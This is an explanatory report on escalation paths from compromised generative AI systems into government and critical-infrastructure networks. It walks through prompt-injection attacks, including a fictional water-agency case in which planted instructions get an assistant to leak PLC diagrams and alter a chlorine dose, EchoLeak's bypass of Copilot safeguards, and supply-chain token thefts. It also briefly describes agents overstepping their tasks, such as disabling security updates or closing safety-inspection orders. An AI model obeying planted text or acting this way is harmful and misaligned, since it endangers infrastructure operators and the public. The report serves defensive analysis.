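# How a compromised generative AI system can reach government and critical infrastructure systems

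## What is connected to what

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images and other content in response to instructions. Government agencies and infrastructure operators use them to search documents, write software and answer questions from the public. Some also run agents, which are generative AI systems that use tools and take actions toward a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and co-authors including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

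A generative AI system needs access to an organisation's files, software and accounts to do useful work. An attacker who compromises it may be able to use that access to reach more important systems. The chain of connections and permissions that makes this possible is called an escalation path. Whether one exists depends on how the organisation's systems are connected and which of them would cause serious harm if they failed.

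### Which systems count as critical

The term "critical environment" covers mission-critical systems, state-critical systems and critical infrastructure. California names all three in the form its agencies must complete for every generative AI system they buy, renew or build. The California Department of Technology defines them in its online glossary, *Technical Definitions*.

Mission-critical systems directly support the essential functions of a single state body. A police dispatch system is one example, because the department lists dispatch among the functions that an agency must keep running or restore within 12 hours. The category also includes systems for less urgent essential functions, such as issuing licences and permits, which can be interrupted for up to 30 days.

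State-critical systems support California's emergency support functions, which divide disaster work among agencies. These systems typically affect several agencies at once. An example would be a platform that fire, health and transport departments use to coordinate an evacuation.

A 2001 federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital to the United States that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government recognises sixteen sectors, including energy, dams, and water and wastewater. The control system of a large dam clearly qualifies. California has a separate category, "critical infrastructure controls", for networks and systems that control assets vital to the state, which matters for a plant that is vital to California but not to the nation.

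An official completing the form has to look elsewhere for these meanings. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), known as SIMM 5305-F, uses the three terms without defining them and refers to two sections of the State Administrative Manual. One, the California Department of General Services' *Definitions* (2025), defines "critical application" but none of the three terms. The other, the California Department of General Services' *Definitions* (2018), is a short paragraph that refers the official to the online glossary. The glossary also changes. The California Department of Technology's *SAM Revision Summary September 2025* (2025) records a new definition of critical infrastructure one month after the latest revision of the form, so agencies that completed the form in August and in October worked from different wordings.

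Older tests also remain alongside newer ones. The California Department of Technology's *Policy Definitions* (2019) classed an application as mission-critical if the agency could not do without it for longer than a recovery time the agency itself had set. It had no state-critical category. The current glossary keeps a recovery-time test for mission-critical "applications" but not for mission-critical "systems". It also has separate state-critical tests for applications and systems. A tax collection system would probably meet the test for applications, which covers damage to the state's fiscal integrity. It is much less clear that it would meet the test for systems, which is based on emergency functions and continuity of government.

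Deciding which physical assets count as critical is no easier. The California Department of Technology's *Recovery and Response Plans for Critical Infrastructure* (2018) offers sample thresholds, such as a dam whose failure would put at least 1,000 people at risk, but agencies need not use them. For water, the only threshold concerns wastewater discharged near a drinking-water intake, and there is none for drinking-water plants. Federal officials have struggled with the same problem. Their national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and came to include petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

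The research service contrasts this asset-by-asset approach with starting from functions, such as supplying electricity, and identifying what each depends on. The second approach is more useful for tracing escalation paths. A scheduling server may be missing from every list of critical assets even though a treatment plant may be unable to run for long without it.

### The parts of a deployment

A generative AI deployment is a generative model together with the application, data sources, tools, accounts and servers through which an organisation uses it. The easiest way to analyse one is to follow a question through it.

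An employee types a question into the application, the program built around the model. The application adds standing instructions, fetches relevant material, sends everything to the model and acts on the reply. Whoever controls the application can read every conversation, rewrite the standing instructions and use any tool the application can use.

The model turns the text it receives into more text. On its own, it cannot reach any other system. An attacker who altered it, for instance by corrupting its training data, would gain influence over the answers everybody gets and any action the application takes based on those answers.

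Data sources are the documents, databases and web pages from which the application fetches material. An attacker who fully controls a source can copy or falsify its contents. Someone who can only add a single document can still attempt prompt injection, which means placing text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. Many deployments also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier sessions. Text planted there can keep affecting answers long after the document it came from has been deleted.

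Connectors are plug-ins, extensions and programming interfaces that let the application read from or act on other systems, such as email or a payments database. An attacker who controls a connector can see the data that pass through it and take any action in the other system that the connector can take. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a tool can also send arbitrary instructions back to the model along with its results.

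The deployment identifies itself to those other systems through accounts, with their passwords, keys and tokens. An attacker who steals a key can log in directly, without going through the AI, and the logs will show a trusted name. The Australian Signals Directorate says that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. It gives the fictional example of a purchasing agent, in which an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments.

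The whole application runs on the host, which is a server or cloud service. An attacker who controls the host usually controls most of the other parts too, including stored keys, files and memory. The attacker may also be able to reach other machines that accept connections from the host but refuse them from the internet. This can happen even if the model works as intended, because the attacker can bypass it.

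### Office networks and industrial networks

Most of these parts belong to information technology (IT), which stores, processes and transmits information. Operational technology (OT) consists of computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. It includes the systems that control factories, power stations, and a building's ventilation, fire protection and door locks. Many of these systems are built around a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a stored program to switch equipment such as pumps and valves in response to sensor readings. Unlike IT faults, which can expose or destroy data, OT faults can injure people. California's glossary defines IT but not OT; its closest term to OT is "critical infrastructure controls".

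Engineers commonly describe an industrial organisation's networks with the Purdue model, which arranges them in layers from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, with seven partner agencies, published guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) that maps typical uses of AI to these layers.

| Purdue level | What it contains | Uses of AI in the joint guidance |
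|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Supplies data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small predictive models in some newer controllers, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including historians (databases of past plant measurements) | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
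| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of IT and OT data |

Predictive models, which estimate a quantity or flag an anomaly, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from the plant. An attacker who compromises a language model therefore usually still has to cross several levels to control equipment such as pumps.

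That distance gives less protection than it seems to. The agencies describe typical practice, which is changing as equipment vendors build AI into some OT devices, and these may need an internet connection to function. Information about the plant also reaches higher network levels more easily than commands reach the equipment. Network diagrams, equipment inventories and controller logic diagrams are ordinary documents. An assistant at level 4 may well have them in its library, and it can leak them without any connection to the plant. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate say such engineering data is highly valuable to attackers and stays valuable because a plant's layout changes slowly.

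### The four stages of an escalation path

An escalation path has four stages. The foothold is the first component the attacker controls. The connection is a link that lets that component send data or commands to another system. The privilege is what that system permits when they arrive. The effect is the resulting harm in the critical environment, such as a leaked secret, a falsified record, a halted service or a change in a physical process.

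In an invented example, a state agency treats and delivers drinking water. Its engineers use a document assistant, a commercial language model that they reach through an application on a server in the office network, at level 4. The assistant searches a library of manuals, network diagrams and PLC logic diagrams, to which outside contractors also upload their reports. It keeps notes on earlier questions and can create and edit orders in the maintenance system through a connector. For all of this it uses one service account, which can read the entire library. The assistant has no link to the PLCs at the treatment plant. Technicians reach those through a separate remote-access server.

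An attacker takes over a contractor's account and uploads a pump inspection report that contains hidden instructions for the model. This foothold gives the attacker control of one document.

Some days later, an engineer asks the assistant about that pump. The application retrieves the report and passes its text to the model. The model's replies can trigger the connector to the maintenance system.

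The contractor's account can only upload reports and see the contractor's own work orders, but the assistant's service account can read the PLC diagrams and edit any order. If the model follows the hidden instructions, it does so with the service account's rights. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that someone without those privileges has induced to use them on their behalf.

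The assistant copies the PLC diagrams into an order that the contractor's account can open. It also alters the chlorine dose in an order for the next day. If an operator carries out that order without checking it, the water treatment changes, even though the attacker never accessed a PLC.

Any of these steps can fail. The model may ignore the hidden text, the operator may notice an odd dose, or the controller may reject a value outside its limits. Even a partly successful attack can give the attacker a second path, because an attacker who has the diagrams knows what lies behind the remote-access server and needs only a way into it.

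Any sensible list of critical systems would include the agency's plant controls and probably its maintenance system. The document assistant could easily be left off because it looks like a search tool.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and AI that oversteps

The main subject is an attacker compromising an organisation's own AI, as happened at the water agency. People often group this with two other situations that call for different defences.

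An attacker can use AI as a tool without compromising the target's own AI system. For example, someone might have a chatbot write a deceptive email that tricks a contractor into revealing a password, then use the password to log in to an agency's remote-access server. The agency's AI assistant plays no part, so switching it off would not stop the attack. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate expect AI-enabled attacks on both IT and OT to become more numerous. An attack can also involve both uses of AI, since an attacker may well use one AI system to write the hidden instructions that compromise another.

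In the other situation, there is no attacker, and an AI system pursues its task in a way that nobody intended. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that should maximise a server's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart. Similarly, the water agency's assistant, told to reduce the backlog of maintenance orders, might close orders for overdue safety inspections, leaving the plant uninspected. It would do this through the same connector and service account privileges that the intruder used.

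## Taking control through the text an AI reads

Anyone who can email an organisation or upload a file to it can attempt the kind of prompt injection used in the water agency example. The attacker in that example did not break into a server or write a malicious program.

### Instructions and data in one text

Well-built software keeps commands separate from the data they work on. A payroll program, for example, can store any surname without running it as a command. Some programs don't keep the two separate, so attackers can type database commands into a web form and the database will run them. Programmers call this SQL injection and can prevent it by sending commands to the database separately from the form's contents.

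A language model has no separate channel for commands. It receives its standing instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one long text, called the context, and predicts what should come next. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give some labels more weight. This makes the model less likely to obey a sentence in a retrieved report, but it still might. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that checking inputs against a fixed format does not reliably help either, because ordinary language has no fixed format.

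In direct prompt injection, the attacker types malicious instructions into the AI system, for example through an agency's public chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants them in an email, document or web page that an innocent user's application fetches. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) dates the direct form to 2022 and the indirect form to 2023. Indirect injection matters more for escalation paths because the model acts with the victim's access. One poisoned page can also affect every user whose application retrieves it. The text may be invisible to those users, and images and audio can also carry the instructions.

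### From an email to a tool call

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. In each round, the model reads the context and either stops or requests a tool by name, with details such as a recipient or an amount. The application runs the tool and adds the result to the context for the next round.

Suppose an official asks an agent to deal with the morning's email. The model requests the mailbox tool, and the application adds the messages to the context, including one from an attacker. The model then chooses its next step based on text that contains both the official's instructions and the attacker's. If it follows the attacker's, it may request a download. The application receives a valid request from its own model and carries it out. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a phishing email could lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware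 in this way.

The official may not notice anything wrong. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a marketing email instructs an agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user receives an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline. A log of the agent's tool calls would show the change, but such logs are usually too long for people to check.

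Wen and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, which can occur together. In control-flow manipulation, the attacker changes which action the agent takes, as when the water agency's assistant copies PLC diagrams into a work order. In data-flow manipulation, the agent takes the action its user wanted, but with corrupted data. For example, when an engineer asks the assistant to write tomorrow's treatment order, planted text might change only the chlorine dose, so the order otherwise looks normal. Planted text can also be disguised as data the agent trusts, such as a sender's name or a record's identifier, without containing any instruction.

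A rule that limits which tools an agent may use can stop some control-flow attacks, but it doesn't prevent a permitted call from containing a wrong value or more data than it should. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five DeepSeek and Claude configurations on the routine task of preparing a product offer, with a customer's age, gender, income and occupation in the context. A memo of the kind an attacker could plant claimed that the task required those details. Depending on the model, protected details ended up in the tool call in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions. The strictest privacy instructions cut the overall rate from 66.7% to 26.7%. The test was small, with 24 sessions per model and invented customers, and no data left the test machine.

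### How planted text persists

Planted text can have several chances to work, because the model rereads it in every later round of the same task. Wen and colleagues tested undefended agents on tasks that took four tool calls. Attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the text arrived with the first tool result, 15% with the second and 6% with the third. The extra chances probably explain much of the difference, although the tasks in which the text arrived late may have differed in other ways.

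The text can also persist after the session ends. In what Brodt and colleagues call retrieval-dependent persistence, it sits in a document, email or calendar entry and takes effect only if a later question causes the application to fetch it. The water agency's pump report would have no effect until somebody asked about that pump. In retrieval-independent persistence, the text gets into the assistant's long-term memory, which the application adds to every conversation. Researchers demonstrated this against ChatGPT in September 2024, using a web page to plant instructions in its memory that leaked data from later conversations.

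Sharing documents makes planted text harder to remove. If an assistant copies the text into a summary and someone saves the summary to the library, the copy can still affect assistants that read it, even after the original report is deleted.

### The promptware kill chain

In security, a "kill chain" is the sequence of steps in an attack. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues proposed one for what they call promptware, prompts that work like malware. They also classified 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column below shows the number of cases in which they recorded each stage.

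| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's training or instructions to refuse, known as jailbreaking | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out which files, tools and agents it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives in memory, messages or documents | 17 |
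| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data or money, runs code or causes a physical effect | 36 |

In the promptware chain, "privilege escalation" means getting the model to take actions it would otherwise refuse, using rights the account already has. In ordinary security, the term means gaining rights the account did not have. An attacker can skip this stage if the planted instructions require only actions the model would take anyway.

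There are many separate demonstrations of initial access, persistence, lateral movement and the final harm, but only one of reconnaissance, from August 2024, and two of command and control, against ChatGPT in October 2024 and Microsoft Copilot in January 2026. Command and control also requires that the planted text persist and that the application fetch material from the internet. In several other attacks, the attacker gained remote control by using the prompt to run code on the host and then installing conventional malware, and no longer needed the model after that.

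No case went through more than five stages, so the full seven-stage sequence is hypothetical. Brodt and colleagues do not treat the order as fixed and say attackers may skip or merge stages.

They also argue that attacks are becoming more elaborate. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and January 2026. These counts add up to 22, although their abstract gives 21. The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers looking for new kinds of attack. Their classification is also generous, since it counts a malicious email that merely stays in a mailbox as persistence.

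### One injection, many victims

An attacker can move laterally within one device. Planted text that reaches the agent coordinating a task can trigger other agents in the same application. An assistant with broad permissions can also open other applications. A 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant used a calendar invitation to manipulate smart-home devices and conduct covert surveillance through Zoom.

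Planted text can also spread from one user to another. In the Morris II demonstration of March 2024, the planted text made an email assistant copy that text into outgoing messages, where the recipients' assistants could read it and do the same. Applications can infect each other without exchanging messages if one writes to a database, ticket system or code repository that another reads.

Brodt and colleagues say this changes the ratio of injections to victims from 1:1 to 1:n. The mechanism is real, but n is unknown. Four of their 11 cases of lateral movement involved an assistant misusing its own broad permissions, which extends the damage without necessarily reaching another victim. For self-copying text to keep spreading, each compromised assistant must on average compromise more than one other. If each sends the text to 20 assistants and one in 50 follows its instructions, the average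 is 0.4 and the outbreak soon dies out. If each instead sent it to a mailing list that reached 500 assistants, the average would be 10 at the same rate.

An attacker can reach many people without lateral movement. A poisoned document in a library that the whole agency searches can affect each employee separately, without any assistant passing anything on.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented case in a widely used office product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. The security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal material from those sources by sending an employee one email.

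An attack would have begun when Copilot retrieved the email while answering an employee's question. Hidden instructions in the email would have made Copilot put sensitive material into a web address in its reply, and the employee's software would have sent the material out by loading that address automatically. The attack got past three safeguards: a filter for planted instructions, the removal of outside links from answers, and a browser rule limiting which sites the page could contact.

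*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account of the flaw. The flaw exposed anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history, the files and messages it had fetched, and details such as the user's and organisation's names. An attacker could instruct the model to pick out the most sensitive material in its context, but could not simply download a whole mailbox.

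"Zero-click" means the victim did not have to open the email or click a link. The victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question. According to Ravia, no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. CISA's entry in the public record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none". Outsiders can do little to check this, because the service runs on Microsoft's servers and a victim would have seen a normal answer, or at most a broken image.

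In the same record, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rated it 7.5. Much of the gap comes from scope, the field that records whether a flaw lets an attacker affect resources beyond the vulnerable component. Microsoft judged that this one did, and NIST judged that it did not. Microsoft's judgement is more useful to an organisation tracing escalation paths, because Copilot mattered to the attacker mainly as a way to reach other systems.

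In June 2026, after the fix, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded another command-injection flaw in the same product. An unauthorised attacker could use it to obtain information.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three conditions for stealing data through a language model: the model reads untrusted text, has access to sensitive data, and can send information out. Copilot met all three conditions, and the water agency's assistant does too.

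### Falsified compliance records

Stolen data is only part of the risk, because organisations also use language models to write records that other people and systems rely on. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, November 2026) tested whether planted text could corrupt such records. Five models produced six kinds of record: product data records, chemical hazard summaries, maintenance work orders, supplier bid summaries, quality inspection reports and customs classifications.

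The researchers planted text that told the model to ignore its instructions, leave out required information, falsify a fact, break the required format or leak confidential details. They either hid this text in the source document or added it to the end of the prompt. Across 3,000 trials, they searched the outputs for signs that the attack had worked.

The attack worked in 1,953 trials, or 65.1%. That average is a poor guide to current systems, because three of the five models were small open ones, on which the attack succeeded more than 83% of the time, and a fourth was GPT-4o, released in 2024, on which it succeeded 55.8% of the time. The most resistant model, a Claude Sonnet model, followed the attacker's text in 10.7% of trials.

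The results for falsification are more worrying. Falsification succeeded in 45% of trials even against Claude, and in 100% against GPT-4o. For maintenance work orders, the task closest to the water agency's, the rate across all models was 97%. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction, such as a note that a reading was wrong and should be replaced, looks less suspicious than a command to ignore all instructions because it resembles a normal request.

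Attacks also succeeded more often when the text came at the end of the prompt (73.2% of trials) than when it was hidden in the document (57.0%). An outside contractor or supplier could usually place text only in the document.

Detecting suspicious text did not always prevent harm. In one trial, Claude detected an instruction to change a price to one cent and kept the correct figure of $11,040. In another, it flagged a confidential reference number as suspicious but still printed the number in its warning.

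The study used synthetic documents and no human reviewers, so it does not measure how often a false record would go undetected in a real agency. A reviewer with the source document would probably catch a one-cent price, but a wrong maintenance interval that looks plausible would be much harder to spot.

### Success rates and repeated attempts

Attack success rates measured in 2026 range from under 1% to over 90%. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average of 19.6% across older and newer models, but with a range this wide, an average is a poor predictor for a particular deployment. Success depends heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets and what the attacker can learn from each.

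Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which a real attacker would first have to work out. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so participants were not running out of attacks that worked.

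Newer models resist those attacks better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, then built an automated attacker from many cooperating AI agents that could still reliably manipulate models that had looked robust. Every model they tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable. They tested Gemini without its usual protections, and the planted instructions were for harmless actions, so the results do not show how often a protected product would do something dangerous.

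Current models also did badly in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tested coding agents whose actions have physical effects. Indirect injection succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases across five configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models. None of the agents refused or asked for confirmation. These percentages appear to rest on few cases, since the overall results are consistent with about 35 episodes per configuration.

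*BrowseSafe++* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on repeated attempts. It tested seven models as web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. An automated attacker started with a fixed text and could revise it, with up to 64 attempts per task. None of the models is its developer's newest.

| Model | Fixed text | Up to 64 attempts | Up to 64 attempts, attacks meant to change something in an application |
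|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Five others | 0.6–4.0% | 78.8–95.4% | 59.5–91.4% |

The last column matters most for critical environments, where changing a record or setting may do more harm than producing a wrong answer. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resisted attacks that changed a record or setting much better than attacks that only altered an answer. The other five models offered little protection against either.

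If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.5% per attempt, 100 attempts give a 39% chance and 500 give 92%. These are rough estimates because real attempts are not independent, and the formula can give a figure that is too high or too low. Based on the fixed-text rates, it gives a 27% chance of success after 64 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 73% for Sonnet 5, but the measured figures were 65% and 31%. An agency therefore cannot judge from a low success rate for a fixed text how its assistant will hold up against an attacker who keeps trying.

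Attackers outside a laboratory often get less feedback. The *BrowseSafe++* attacker could revise its text after seeing how the agent behaved, whereas someone who emails an agency may never learn what its assistant did. But many agencies use commercial products, so an attacker can buy the same product and test texts on it privately before sending the agency one that worked.

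## Entry through plug-ins, vendors and development systems

Prompt injection works only if a model follows the attacker's text, but an attacker can also tamper with the software around the model or steal a key that the deployment uses. A model that resisted every planted instruction would not have prevented the break-ins described below. Security specialists call these supply-chain attacks, because the attacker reaches an organisation through something supplied by someone else.

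### Connectors and software libraries

Most of the code in a generative AI application comes from outside the organisation that runs it. Developers build the application from libraries, which are packages of ready-made code they download from public collections such as PyPI, the main one for the Python programming language. Libraries usually depend on other libraries, so a team that installs one may receive dozens that it never chose. All this code normally runs with the application's rights, so if an attacker alters one library, that library can read any file or key the application can.

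A connector carries the same risk and often has an account on another system. The Australian Signals Directorate warns of "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool under a legitimate or similar name. Some agents choose tools by reading their descriptions, and they more often choose those described persuasively. An agent may also download a new package during a task, before anyone has checked it.

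In a fictional example from the agency, an organisation adds an outside scheduling component to an agent that handles support tickets. The agent checks the component's permissions only at start-up, so when an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps accepting its requests instead of checking each one, as it should. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

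### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets an application send requests in a single format to more than 100 language models. It is an attractive target because a gateway typically holds an organisation's keys to every model provider it uses.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Both contained a program that searched the computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

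LiteLLM's developers used Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for security weaknesses, in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages each release. Attackers had compromised Trivy a few days before the attack on LiteLLM. LiteLLM believes they used credentials stolen in the Trivy attack to publish directly on PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. The source code on GitHub, a service where developers store and share code, remained clean, so a customer who inspected it carefully would have found nothing wrong.

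Anyone who installed the newest version of LiteLLM during those 40 minutes received the malicious code. Some teams that had never chosen LiteLLM also received it, because an agent framework they used installed LiteLLM automatically. Teams that had fixed, or "pinned", an older version number were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image, which also uses pinned versions.

The best-known victim is Mercor, an AI company whose business includes labelling data. The Record reports that Mercor confirmed an incident tied to LiteLLM and that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of its data. *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches*, by the security company Hudson Rock, cites reports of a much larger theft of about four terabytes, including source code and records with the Social Security numbers and biometric data of more than 40,000 contractors. Mercor's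 confirmation does not establish the size of the breach.

The campaign also spread from one software supplier to another. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, attackers published two malicious versions of a library from Telnyx, a telephone and messaging company. Telnyx said its communications network and customer data were unaffected. Hudson Rock links this attack to the same campaign, though it inferred much of its account of how the attackers moved between organisations from stolen logs.

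### The European Commission and other names in the stolen data

The European Commission was among the victims of the Trivy compromise, although the attackers did not get in through LiteLLM. The Commission received a compromised version of the scanner through its normal software updates. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, believes the attackers used it to obtain a key to part of the Commission's Amazon cloud on 19 March 2026. They then used the key to copy data relating to websites that the Commission hosts for up to 71 clients.

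The stolen data included at least 51,992 files of outgoing email, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026). Most were automated notifications with little content, but some bounced messages may have contained text that members of the public had submitted. The Commission's security team detected the breach on 24 March, five days after it began. BeyondMachines reports that the websites stayed online and that officials said internal systems were unaffected.

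The compromised Trivy scanner gave attackers a way into both a government cloud and a widely used AI library. Neither Trivy nor the hosting service is an AI system, so an agency that examined only the AI-specific parts of its deployment would miss the compromise.

In August 2026, researchers published much longer lists of organisations whose credentials appeared in the stolen data. Hudson Rock matched 118,829 build pipeline runs to nearly 2,500 organisations, including the telecommunications companies BT and Orange and the industrial equipment maker Siemens. TechRadar reports that the defence contractor Thales also appears in the data, and that some of the credentials still worked nearly five months after the theft.

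These lists show only possible exposure. The Hacker News (2026) explains that some entries, including the one for Siemens, rest on the names of code repositories, which support only medium confidence. An entry also does not show that anyone used the credentials, and a working key might open only a test account. An operator's name on a list is therefore not evidence that an attacker reached a telephone network or an industrial controller.

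### How a token replaces a password

Many AI connectors run on a vendor's servers and need access to a customer's accounts. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, lets an employee grant this access without sharing a password. With the password, the vendor could do everything the employee can do.

Suppose an employee wants an AI assistant to read a work mailbox. The employee logs in at the email provider's own site, perhaps with a password and a code from a phone. The provider lists the permissions the assistant's vendor has requested, and the employee approves them. The provider issues the vendor an access token, a string of characters that represents those permissions. The vendor's software sends the token with each request, and the provider returns the email.

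The vendor never learns the password, and the token can give more limited access than the password would. But providers commonly accept a token from anyone who presents it. Someone who steals the token can use it without entering the password or the code from the phone, because the employee already entered them when approving the connection.

Access tokens often expire within hours, so vendors usually also hold refresh tokens, which they exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee again. Changing the employee's password does not necessarily cancel either kind of token. Someone has to revoke the permission itself, which the employee may have forgotten granting.

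A vendor with a thousand customers may store access tokens for all of them in one place. Vendors of agents are especially attractive targets because an agent that works across email, files and calendars needs permission to use all three.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other services. Many connected it to Salesforce, where companies keep sales records and support requests.

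The security firm Mandiant found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to a summary in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The attacker downloaded source code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' OAuth tokens.

In September 2025, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub, or from there into the cloud environment. Mandiant's final summary partly explains how the attacker reached the cloud environment. The attacker searched for secrets through GitHub and copied some that were stored in environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs. The attacker probably used those secrets to get into the cloud environment, although Mandiant does not say so.

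From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the main aim was to find credentials. The attacker searched the exported data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

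The internet services company Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed timeline of the attack. The attacker used a stolen credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days studying what it held. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare first heard that it was a victim on 23 August, six days after the theft.

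The support cases contained 104 Cloudflare access tokens. People sometimes paste tokens into a message when they need help, although Cloudflare did not ask customers to send them. An infrastructure operator that had never used Drift could therefore have exposed a token through a support request to a company that did. Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens and found no suspicious activity linked to them.

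The attacker may have tried to use credentials in this way. On 9 August, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attacker tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare could not tell where it came from. It may have come from an earlier Drift victim.

As well as accessing Salesforce, the attacker used a separate Drift email connection to read email in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to accounts connected to Drift, not to other accounts in the same organisation. The software company Elastic found one exposed mailbox, but its Salesforce data was untouched. Google at first repeated Salesloft's view that only customers who had connected Salesforce were affected. Two days later it told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected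 to Drift as potentially compromised.

The published investigations describe access only to business data and the credentials inside it. Cloudflare said that none of its services or infrastructure had been compromised. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported in *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) that the incident was confined to its customer-records platform. Google's and Salesloft's accounts do not name the 700 organisations, so it is unclear from them how many were public bodies or infrastructure operators. Neither account contains evidence that the attacker reached a control system.

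### Vercel and Context.ai

Drift's customers knew that they used it, but an attacker reached Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, through an AI vendor that did not have Vercel as a customer.

In June 2025, the AI company Context.ai launched an office suite for individual users. Its agents could make presentations and spreadsheets and act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Context.ai says Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed this. An employee can grant such access without any purchase or contract for a security team to review.

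Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. Context.ai detected a break-in to its Amazon cloud environment in March, hired investigators, told one customer and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, after receiving information from Vercel, that the attacker had probably taken OAuth tokens too. Shutting down the environment could not disable any tokens the attacker had already copied, because Google, not Context.ai, decided whether to accept them.

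According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached internal systems and read customers' environment variables. Vercel does not explain how access through the office suite became control of the whole Google account.

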